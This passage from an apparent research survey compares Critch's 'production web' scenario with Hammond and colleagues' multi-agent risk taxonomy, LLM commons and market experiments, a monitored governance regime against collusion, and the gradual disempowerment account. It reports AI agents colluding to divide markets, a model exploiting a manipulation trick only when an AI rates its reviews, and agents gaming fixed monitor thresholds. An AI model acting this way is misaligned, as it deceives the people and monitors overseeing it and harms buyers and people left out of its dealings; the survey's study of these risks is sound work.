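Hammond and colleagues come closest to discussing the production web stories in their survey of related work. They write that Critch's papers with Krueger and with Russell frame catastrophic risks in terms of delegation and responsibility. They credit both papers with "illuminating vignettes" but want to provide "more concrete examples at a more modest scale". The vignettes include the early version of the production web in ARCHES and its 2023 retelling, but Hammond and colleagues describe neither.

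The report cites *TASRA* again for an eventual "loss of control" that may follow when the failures of connected systems accumulate. It also cites Kulveit's work on gradual disempowerment and a book by Russell for the same phrase, but does not explain how automated companies might cause this loss of control. By the standard used here, the report therefore cites the production web stories through ARCHES and *TASRA* but does not retell them.

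### What the scope rules admit

Hammond and colleagues prefer modest examples because of the limits they set for themselves. They look for specific mechanisms and leave out any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single AI system. This excludes ordinary alignment, including much of the argument about whether the automated chief executive is misaligned. They concentrate on advanced AI and technical questions. Wherever possible, they use real events, earlier research or new experiments instead of "merely hypothetical speculation", and propose fairly narrow research projects.

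The flash crash suits these rules well, even though the simple trading programs of 2010 were nothing like today's AI agents. It is a real event that involved several systems, and its mechanism is specific enough to suggest a remedy. Researchers can also measure it in prices, trading volume and minutes. The report therefore gives the crash a full case study, but gives none to a network of advanced automated companies, which has no historical record.

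The report's rules still allow some hypothetical cases. Its taxonomy includes emergent agency without a case study, and Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also suggest that groups of AI systems might eventually improve themselves even if no single system could. They could have treated a self-sufficient supply network as a speculative risk in the same way. Its absence may be due as much to its scale, and to how much economics and law it involves, as to the lack of a real example.

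This difference also affects what one can learn from the crash. During the crash, everyone could see prices falling within minutes, and a short halt in trading cost little by comparison. In a production web, prices look excellent for years, so a circuit breaker that responds to sudden price changes would never go off. By the time people recognise the danger, they depend on the system they want to stop.

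### From the story to the taxonomy

Hammond and colleagues do not compare their categories with the four-step analysis in *TASRA*. The comparison below is this reference's own.

| Step in the 2023 retelling | Closest match in the 2025 report | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads while it benefits its users | The introduction's account of why agents will spread | Early benefits as part of the danger |
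| Competition makes institutions hand over control and favour automated partners | Selection pressures and network effects | Pressure on whole companies, and trade in physical goods |
| People cannot agree when or how much to stop | Conflict, and the discussion of governance | People who need the system they are trying to stop |
| A closed loop loses its reasons to protect people | Collusion, emergent agency and "loss of control" | A test of whether the loop still needs people |

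Hammond and colleagues present the first step of the production web story mainly as a prediction. They expect agents that act without a human in the loop to have an advantage over those that need one, and cite this as a reason to study groups of agents now. They do not study that advantage as a risk in itself, though it starts the production web.

The second step has the closest match in the report. In discussing network effects, Hammond and colleagues consider what happens if AI systems prefer to deal with other AI systems because those systems are faster, cheaper or more compatible, or because of some bias. This preference could make AI systems more central to a network than anyone intended, or suddenly change global trade as cheap deals between machines replace expensive ones between people. In a harmless case, programs meant to improve an online forum ended up talking among themselves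 and sidelining its human members.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also proposes measuring how much interaction occurs between people, between people and AI systems, and between AI systems alone. Simulations could show whether AI systems prefer each other when they have a free choice. These proposals make the preference for automated trading partners something researchers can study. The passage does not cite Critch, so it is evidence of a shared concern rather than of borrowing.

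### Two parts of the story that do not fit

None of the categories was designed for a supply loop that no longer needs human customers. Miscoordination does not apply, because the companies coordinate very well. Conflict does not apply either, because the definition excludes outcomes on the Pareto frontier, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose the story ends with machines getting 10 and people getting 0, when another arrangement would have given each side 8. The second arrangement would be much better for people but worse for the machines, so the first outcome does not count as conflict. It would count only if the companies could keep people alive without giving anything up. Christiano thought they would have to give up very little, but even that is enough to exclude the case.

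The report's definition of collusion fits the production web better. Hammond and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include undesirable cooperation between agents whose interests complement each other, and the companies' trade eventually fits that description. But the methods they discuss are mainly for markets where firms keep prices too high, or for language models that exchange hidden messages. The production web's prices are very low, and its companies need not trade in secret. Making them compete harder, the usual answer to price-fixing, would strengthen the pressure that created the web.

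Network monitoring could reveal part of the loop by showing that automated companies deal more and more with each other, but it would not show whether they could manage without people. A company may sell most of its output to other automated companies and still depend on human technicians for one essential repair. An overseer would have to record what each company needs, as in the earlier test for companies that can supply one another. Hammond and colleagues recommend "ecosystem graphs", which trace technical and commercial dependencies between data, models and their uses. Such graphs would also have to include electricity, raw materials and spare parts to detect a production web.

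In the stories, people fail to agree on a shutdown, and the report partly covers this. Its definition of conflict includes governments that weaken their laws to compete with each other, as happens in Critch's version with strict and lax regulators. Hammond and colleagues also expect private companies to do too little about risks they share, and note that international oversight of AI has been slow. But most of their proposals assume that somebody is still able and willing to intervene, whether by pausing a market, reversing an agent's actions or restricting what developers may release. The report doesn't describe people who know the danger and still keep the system running because they would go hungry without it.

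### Is a smaller problem a better one?

The case for working at a modest scale is that researchers can make progress now. While the report was in progress, Hammond gave a talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in which he argued that too little work was being done but that there were "lots of ways to make progress". The driving experiment supports his claim. It has two specified models, a clear failure, a measurable failure rate and an obvious improvement to aim for, so it meets the yardstick for a research problem even if, as Hammond and colleagues admit, the simulation may not reflect real traffic.

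Another of their experiments is more relevant to the production web, where boards and regulators might well use automated auditors. They trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents describing a trick that can manipulate other language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would receive the highest possible score. When told that another language model would rate the reviews, it used the trick in about 4% of cases and received a score of 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10. When told that people would rate them, it never tried the trick. The result is limited because the training documents described the trick, but it gives researchers a way to test whether an automated auditor is easier to fool than a human one.

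One can object that researchers miss the economy-wide mechanism when they study its parts separately. A preference for automated partners may be harmless while companies still need people, and companies that need no people may be harmless if strong courts control them. Critch's stories are about how such conditions combine. Hammond and colleagues accept the general point, since they warn that a system may work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. Research projects can likewise each find their own part of the economy safe and together miss the danger.

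The objection is sound, but it applies more to the report's selection of problems than to small-scale work. The report itself recommends simulated economies for studying emergent behaviour. In the market simulation suggested earlier, a researcher could start with a few automated firms that need one input from people, let the firms develop a substitute, and compare how much of their output people receive before and after. If people received much less, that would support the last step of the story. This experiment would be no more ambitious than several that the report proposes, and it would include the part of the production web that the report's categories leave out.

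### The taxonomy in later work

By 2026, researchers were using the taxonomy to organise a growing field. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, lists all three failure modes and all seven risk factors. It focuses on collusion, highlighting the use of markets as a central example and the danger of covert communication. It also describes work by Idowu and colleagues, who adapted remedies for human collusion to AI agents and found it hard to separate harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. Critch's 2021 post also had no test for this distinction.

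*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites Hammond and colleagues for the seven factors in its category of multi-agent risks, but its own description of the category lists only collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, harmful emergent behaviour and poor coordination. It omits selection pressures, perhaps because a benchmark usually tests agents at one moment, while selection changes a population over time. Someone who designed tests from this shorter list could miss the factor most relevant to automated companies.

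The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* introduces proposals for governing groups of agents, based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. It argues that current risk management frameworks are not equipped for systems in which different companies' agents interact. Critch and Russell made a similar point about auditing companies one at a time, but the concern is now common enough that it may not have come from them.

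The AI Risk Repository is the clearest example of how the taxonomy and the stories have become separated. In their entry on multi-agent risks, Slattery and colleagues use the same three failure modes and seven risk factors as the 2025 report, so they very likely borrowed them. They placed the risks from *TASRA* elsewhere in the repository, so a researcher who looks up multi-agent risks there will find the newer categories but not the production web.

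## Experiments with competing AI agents and the rules that govern them

Since 2024, researchers have put groups of language models into small artificial societies to see whether they exhaust a shared resource, reward selfishness or divide up a market. Each experiment below closely resembles a single step of the production web stories, though none simulates a production web. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report recommends modest, measurable projects of this kind and cites several of the earlier ones.

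### A shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource they can use up. In the fishing version, five agents that run on the same language model share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and fishing ends. A group survives if its stock lasts 12 months.

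The agents can safely take half the stock each month, because it grows back. With a full lake, that is 10 tons each. Taking slightly more ruins the lake. If every agent keeps taking 12 tons a month, the second month starts with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 tons they would take together.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about shepherds on a common pasture and factory owners who pollute a river, and ran each version five times per model. Groups of GPT-4o agents survived in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Eight other models in the main comparison never survived, and most of their groups collapsed in the first month or soon after. When the researchers stopped the better models from talking, agents overused the resource by 22% more. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much made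 the resource last about four months longer on average. But when a greedy newcomer joined a settled group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

GovSim does not closely test the ending of the production web stories, in which resources also run out, because its agents depend on what they deplete. An agent that empties the lake catches nothing the next month, so it has a selfish reason to hold back. The companies in the stories do not need oxygen, so they could plan and cooperate perfectly and still use it up. The factory version is closer, but its owners also have to stop producing when the clean water runs out. Researchers could let the factories run on dirty water and add villagers who drink from the river but own no factory. They could then measure how long the water stays drinkable, with and without a rule that lets the villagers limit pollution.

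Piatti and colleagues cite ARCHES, along with two works on cooperative AI, to support the general point that the safety of multi-agent systems needs more attention. They cite neither the 2021 stories nor the 2023 retelling. They took their scenarios from fishery economics and from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, so the problem they study is much older than Critch's post.

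Newer models still have this problem, though the older survival rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a modified fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and retires permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover that. A full lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need 35, yet 52.5% of the 40 groups lasted 12 rounds without losing an agent to poverty. When the lake gradually shrank, so that supply over the whole run only just matched the agents' needs, the figure was 5%.

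Better reasoning may not be enough to stop models from depleting their resources. Piatti and colleagues found that models that did well on tests of the necessary reasoning also made their resources last longer. The connection is less consistent in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which compares eleven models including GPT-5 and o3. Some models, such as o4-mini, answered several kinds of test question almost perfectly and still ran out of resources early. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews other experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating would not have left them worse off.

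Agents in these experiments do not always avoid a danger they understand, which weakens one argument against the production web stories. Christiano thought that companies as well informed as those in the stories would see the disaster coming and avoid it. However, he was talking about companies that share their owners' interests, and nobody asked these agents to look after people who would die if the agents failed.

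### Which agents survive?

In the stories, companies that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a simpler kind of selection. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in changing pairs for 12 rounds. One member of each pair decides how many units to give away, and the other receives twice that number. Everyone can become rich if everyone is generous, but an agent does better in the short run by keeping its units and accepting gifts. Before deciding, the giver learns how generous its partner was in the previous round, and how generous that partner's own partner had been before that.

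After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survives. Six new agents replace the rest, read the survivors' strategies and scores, and write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes compare this to users or developers replacing AI agents that have fallen behind. Generosity can last under this rule if agents give little to partners who were stingy, because stinginess then no longer helps an agent survive.

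With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew over ten generations in three of five runs. The first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its units on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Small differences at the start may therefore determine the outcome, although five runs are too few to locate a threshold. With GPT-4o, average wealth declined in every run. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs before cooperation collapsed. Vallinder and Hughes then let agents spend units to reduce a partner's wealth. Gemini agents did this in about 14% of encounters and made their groups poorer.

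Vallinder and Hughes cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Hughes co-wrote, but nothing by Critch. They warn that agents working for different firms might cooperate to manipulate prices, and ask how agents could learn to cooperate only when it benefits people. They cannot answer this with their game, because it includes nobody whom the agents' cooperation could harm. For the same reason, the game doesn't model Critch's worry about machines colluding to the exclusion of humans.

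Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used newer models and much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, half for a user who puts the group first and half for a selfish one. The models then turned each strategy into a short program. In one game, every player either keeps 1 unit or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 units. But a contributor gets back only half of its own unit in a group of 4, and about 3% in a group of 64.

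The researchers then simulated 512 users who compare their results and copy each other. The copying rule is the formula from the previous section for companies that imitate more profitable rivals, with β set to 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Selection is therefore fairly gentle. Even a user with the worst possible payoff copies one with the best possible payoff only 73% of the time. Over 2,000 generations, this was still enough to make cooperation rare in the large groups:

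| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Cooperative share, 4 | Cooperative share, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare here is the players' total payoff, scaled from the worst possible result to the best. Small groups probably do better because some happen to contain only cooperative agents, which earn so much that other users copy them. A group of 64 hardly ever contains only cooperative agents.

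Willis and colleagues' simulation comes closer to Critch's control loop than the other experiments do, because no user has to want the result; each user only copies someone who is doing better. But the simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, the kind of friction that Adam Shimi found missing from the 2021 stories. The results are also sensitive to β, though larger groups remain riskier. Anyone looking for Critch's "tolerable level" of competitive pressure could add a switching cost to their published code and test how high it must be for cooperation to survive in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues cite the 2025 multi-agent risks report, which Joel Leibo also co-wrote, but none of Critch's texts.

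### Prices at the petrol pump

Economists can study automated pricing in real markets. Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017, and Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu examined its effects in a 2020 working paper. They had detailed price data but no record of which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopted the software might have differed from others in ways that also affected their margins, so the economists used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters to account for this.

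They estimated that adopting the software raised a station's margin by 9%, but only where it had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review simulations with similar results, in which simple learning programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

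Higher petrol margins are a different problem from the one in the stories, because colluding firms gain by competing less and charging more, whereas the production web arises from fierce competition and very low prices. The petrol study also gives little support to the idea that companies must automate to keep up. Critch's control loop depends on the first company to automate gaining an advantage, but in a two-station market, margins did not rise until both stations had the software. Margins are not conclusive evidence, though, because a station that adopts the software alone might still sell more petrol or save on staff.

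### Changing the rules around the agents

Critch's second remedy was to change how companies interact rather than what each one wants. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, applies a similar approach to AI agents. It seems to be the DeepMind paper that helped inspire the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call. Pierucci and colleagues, in a paper also called *Institutional AI*, summarise the DeepMind paper's argument that artificial general intelligence may not arrive as a single system, but may come from many specialised agents that delegate tasks to each other and trade on shared infrastructure. Such a network raises the problems of emergent agency and accountability that Hammond and colleagues describe.

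Tomašev and colleagues want markets in which agents do best by following the rules. They therefore propose permanent digital identities for agents, records that nobody can alter, and "smart contracts", programs that set a task's limits and check that an agent has kept to them. The records could restore the paper trail that the auditors in the stories lost, though they would not show whether a transaction serves people.

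In January 2026, nine researchers, most of them at the Italian research group DEXAI, published two papers that responded to this proposal. In the framework paper, Pierucci and colleagues give three reasons why training individual models may not be enough. Models can acquire goals their developers did not intend, and they may ignore safety instructions that conflict with those goals. Agents that behave well alone can also end up colluding when they interact. This third problem, which the paper calls "agentic alignment drift", is the closest to Critch's concern. To complement training, Pierucci and colleagues propose designing an environment in which following the rules is each agent's best strategy, whatever its goals.

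The companion paper, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, states when such rules should deter collusion. Let Δπ be what a firm gains per round by colluding, *p* the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, and *S* the expected loss from that penalty. A firm has no reason to collude if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 dollars and the regulator catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least 200 dollars to offset the expected gain. The same reasoning explains why strict regulators fail in one of Critch's stories. When companies can leave, the expected penalty falls even if the written fine stays the same.

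### A market with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their approach in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The researchers wanted to reproduce a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which agents divided such a market between them without communicating.

Lin and colleagues' parameters show why firms do this. One firm can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, while the other has the opposite costs. Each product's price is 100 dollars minus half the number of units on sale. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63 dollars. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units for 70 dollars each and earns about 25% more. The firms don't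 have to exchange messages, because each can see how much the other produces.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, the agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market and imposed penalties. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds and keep notes on their plans.

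The third set of rules is a governance graph, a public file that lists the legal states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can receive a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension, during which it produces nothing. A program called the Oracle looks for four signs of collusion: firms changing output together, output that becomes suspiciously similar, a high concentration of sales in one firm, and firms that specialise in one product. When the Oracle finds evidence, a second program, the Controller, moves the firm to another state, using only the moves the file permits, and logs every move. Both firms receive a notice each round with their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover.

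Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A firm can reduce them by earning credits for two rounds of improved behaviour. In the worked example, about a fifth of a colluding firm's profit comes from collusion. If the firm considers only one round and ignores the minimum fine, a 35% fine deters it when the chance of being fined is at least 56%, and a 100% fine deters it when the chance is at least about 20%.

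To measure collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared each run with the competitive result for the same costs. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, and specialisation by how much a firm's output varied across products. They placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run is in tier 4 if, for example, concentration is more than 80% above the competitive level. Complete division in the worked example would put concentration about 86% above that level.

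| Result | No added rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average total profit, in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents the average tier rose from 2.93 without the ban to 3.60 with it. The governance graph lowered the average tier for all six combinations of models. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs, and only nine runs had no enforcement action.

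### What the fines show

This is good evidence that enforced rules can change how AI agents behave in a market when written instructions do not. Six combinations of models is a small sample, but the effect is large and always in the same direction. The researchers also fixed the rules before collecting the final results, so they are less likely to have picked the rules that looked best.

It is not entirely clear which part of the rules worked. Under the governance graph, firms received fines and regular notices that included advice to make both products. Firms under the written ban received the same text every round, so some of the improvement could come from regular feedback. Testing a fourth set of rules, with notices but no fines, would show how much.

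The rules also penalise some of the outcomes the researchers use to measure success. A firm can avoid fines by making more of its expensive product, which lowers its tier even if buyers gain little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without giving up the behaviour the thresholds are meant to prevent. Their main results cover concentration, specialisation and profit, but not the prices buyers paid, which would measure harm more directly.

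For the production web, the more important difference is the rules' purpose. The governance graph makes two firms compete when they would rather share the market, which is the opposite of what Critch wanted. The researchers changed the rules, as Critch's second remedy requires, but to solve a different problem. The paper cites Critch only as a co-author of a 2021 paper on why AI systems might seek power, so there is no sign that his stories prompted the experiment.

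The method may be more useful here than the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect that the same structure of warnings, penalties and recovery could work in other settings if designers changed what the Oracle looks for. It could monitor the share of a company's output that goes to people, or whether a company still holds meetings where humans can correct its decisions. But the Oracle in the experiment sees every firm's output, and no firm can leave its jurisdiction. The regulators in Critch's stories lack both advantages.

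In Rehm's fishery, agents made the rules themselves by writing laws as short programs, testing them and voting on them. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of groups that lasted without losing anyone to poverty from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake became too small to feed all five agents, lawmaking raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%. Adding a shared reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to redistribute the reserve and kept all five members alive.

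The agents often proposed laws to remove a member, which would have reduced demand for fish, but they usually rejected them. In a separate test, they approved such a law 8% of the time if a preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Adding a single sentence could also change how often agents voted for their own removal, from 2.5% of the time to 91%. Instructions can clearly influence these models, even though a written ban did little in the Cournot market, possibly because the market rewarded firms for ignoring the ban round after round, while Rehm's agents were voting on a single law.

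Rehm presents his work as an extension of GovSim and does not discuss the production web. His fishery experiment suggests another problem with leaving regulation to automated companies, because even when agents write sensible laws, they write them for the members who vote. Nobody outside the group eats the fish, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents would protect someone who has no vote.

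### Missing companies, suppliers and customers

Three features of the production web matter most for its ending. Companies enter the market and fail, they buy real inputs from each other, and a shrinking share of what they make reaches people. None of these experiments includes all three, and most include none of them in full.

| Experiment | Entry and failure | Trade in real inputs | Output that reaches people |
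|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | One greedy newcomer, on schedule | None | No people in the model |
| Vallinder and Hughes | New agents replace the poorer half | None, only gifts of one abstract unit | No people in the model |
| Willis and colleagues | Users copy each other, but their number is fixed | None | No separate group of people |
| Rehm | Poor agents leave, and nobody replaces them | None, though laws can move wealth | No people in the model |
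| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Suspended firms return | None, because costs are fixed numbers | Buyers get everything, by assumption |

Vallinder and Hughes come closest on the first item, since unsuccessful agents disappear and new ones learn from the survivors. But their experiment always has twelve agents, and no agent enters because it has spotted an opportunity. In a real market, a firm with no human managers could start up and take business from an established rival that would never have automated. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list entry and exit among the things their experiment leaves out.

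An experiment can show companies becoming self-sufficient only if they start out buying inputs from others. The Cournot firms have a cost of 40 or 50 dollars a unit, but no person or agent receives the money. If the firms had to buy machine parts from other agents and labour from people, researchers could see whether they replaced the labour first and whether they then stopped selling to the people they no longer paid.

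The Cournot market represents buyers only as an equation that turns output into a price. They purchase whatever the firms make, so the share of output that reaches them cannot fall. The production web becomes dangerous when companies find other companies to sell to, which cannot happen in this market. Vallinder and Hughes mention a 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which restaurants compete for customers in a virtual town. Unlike the Cournot buyers, these customers can choose where to eat, but they are also AI agents.

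### From a few agents to an economy

The number of agents can greatly change the result. In the shared-resource game of Willis and colleagues, groups of 4 achieved 91% of the possible welfare, while groups of 64 achieved only 15%. If five agents preserve a lake in a simulation, that is therefore weak evidence that 5,000 companies would preserve a river. Failure in a small group also doesn't prove that a large one would fail, because an economy has courts, owners and governments, which these simulations mostly leave out.

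The choice of model also affected the outcome in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, contrary to Critch's claim that the process does not depend on who takes part. Claude agents often built up cooperation under the same rules that led GPT-4o agents to give less and less. In the large groups of Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies won all three games, although GPT-5.4 Mini supplied most of the selfish agents in two games and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest share in the third. All six combinations of models also colluded in the Cournot market. So a process may become more agent-agnostic as groups grow or incentives strengthen. These experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that, but researchers could test it by swapping models while increasing the size of a group.

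Most of these experimenters also chose fairly small, cheap models, and Willis and colleagues set theirs to low reasoning to save money. Rehm found that turning on extended reasoning raised survival in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, entirely because agents became more willing to remove members. A company that could afford a stronger model might behave quite differently, and not necessarily in a way that is better for everyone.

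A small simulation can still refute a general claim. Vallinder and Hughes showed that language models do not always learn to cooperate, and the Cournot experiment showed that a written ban does not always prevent collusion. Small simulations can also compare two rules under the same conditions, but they cannot establish how likely an outcome is in the real economy. For example, GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% does not indicate how often real companies would exhaust a fishery.

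Some of the mechanisms occur outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues describe AI crawlers, programs that collect training data from the web, whose competing downloads overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline. The crawlers needed the sites to keep working, so this resembles GovSim's lake more than the end of a production web. To find out whether anything similar could happen to a whole industry, researchers would need to use data on that industry to set the number of firms, the cost of switching and the intensity of selection. They would also need a measure of how much influence people still have over the industry, a question that work on gradual disempowerment addresses for the whole economy.

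## The 2025 account of gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures little by little, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steady improvements in AI could be enough to cause this, and that the loss could become permanent and even lead to extinction. The paper appeared in January, a month before the report on multi-agent risks, and Jan Kulveit worked on both. David Krueger, another of the six authors, had written ARCHES with Critch, so he already knew an early version of the production web.

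### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The other is that none of these systems can work without people. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important and easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could run without them.

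In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Coffee is available because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and people can afford it because they are paid for their own work. If AI did the work, most people would lose their income and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the more complicated ones, but AI may be able to do those too.

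States depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. Countries that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often give them less say, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. It could also automate its police and army, replacing people who can refuse orders. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on citizens may matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them.

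Cultures depend on people to spread ideas. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, but it could outlast them if AI systems also created and spread ideas. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

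Attempts to repair one failing system can put more strain on another. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against further limits.

This argument fills a gap in the last step of the 2023 retelling, where the companies become harmful only if the law also fails. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the law might fail because the governments that write and enforce it could lose their own reasons to serve people.

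### Comparison with the production web

Competition drives disempowerment in both accounts. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people to similarly fall behind their rivals. But some of the pressures they describe don't require competition. Students who expect AI to replace accountants may stop studying accounting, which gives firms another reason to automate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI system with the goal of protecting human welfare could have reason to weaken people's power to overrule it. If so, Critch's remedy of reducing competitive pressure would block only one route to disempowerment.

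Gradual disempowerment, unlike the production web, does not require a closed supply loop. If automated companies still needed people for 5% of their work, the loop would not be closed, but the government might already collect most of its taxes from those companies and have little reason to listen to anyone else. Extinction is harder to explain without a closed loop, because the companies would have a reason to keep some people alive, and those people could threaten to strike. Something like a production web is therefore probably necessary for gradual disempowerment to end in extinction, though Kulveit and colleagues do not treat it as a separate step.

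Neither account requires an AI system that disobeys its user. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as AI systems, and argue that a society can drift away from what people want while every AI system in it follows instructions. They therefore face Christiano's question of why loyal systems would not warn and help their owners. Part of their answer is that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. But they also propose AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition. If such delegates worked, they would do much of what Christiano expected from aligned companies.

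The two accounts differ most in how they end. In the 2021 stories, people die out as the companies deplete land, water and oxygen. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may live well on dividends or a basic income but no longer influence the economy much. If the economy grew tenfold while people's spending only doubled, consumer spending would fall from 70% of GDP to 14%, even though people could buy twice as much. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

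Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. This loss comes earlier than extinction but is harder to recognise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low influence from a permanent loss of influence, in which people also have no realistic way to regain it. An overseer would therefore have to estimate both how much influence people have now and how much they could regain.

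### What the paper credits to Critch

Kulveit and colleagues cite three of Critch's texts. They mention ARCHES for asking what existential risks AI might create and for urging researchers to consider the side effects of many interacting systems, but they leave out its scenario about autonomous corporations. They cite *TASRA* in their introduction as one of several works on large-scale risks from AI. In their survey of related work, they write that one of its risks "matches ours" and quote most of the four-step summary, including the term "production web".

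The third text is a 2024 post about what Critch called extinction by industrial dehumanization. In it he gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen through the automation of industries that could together sustain an economy without people, and he placed 80% of the probability between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is his own judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues do not adopt it.

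"Gradual Disempowerment" does not cite the 2021 post or use the term "robust agent-agnostic process". By the standard used in this report, it cites the production web and briefly retells it through a quotation. The authors' word "matches" indicates a resemblance but doesn't establish whether they borrowed anything. Their central claim about dependence on people rests on other work, including Tilly's history of states and research on oil economies. They credit Scott Alexander with the idea of automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors, as Critch had done.

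### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure disempowerment so that people can detect it. For the economy, they suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. For culture, they propose tracking how much widely consumed content is still created by people.

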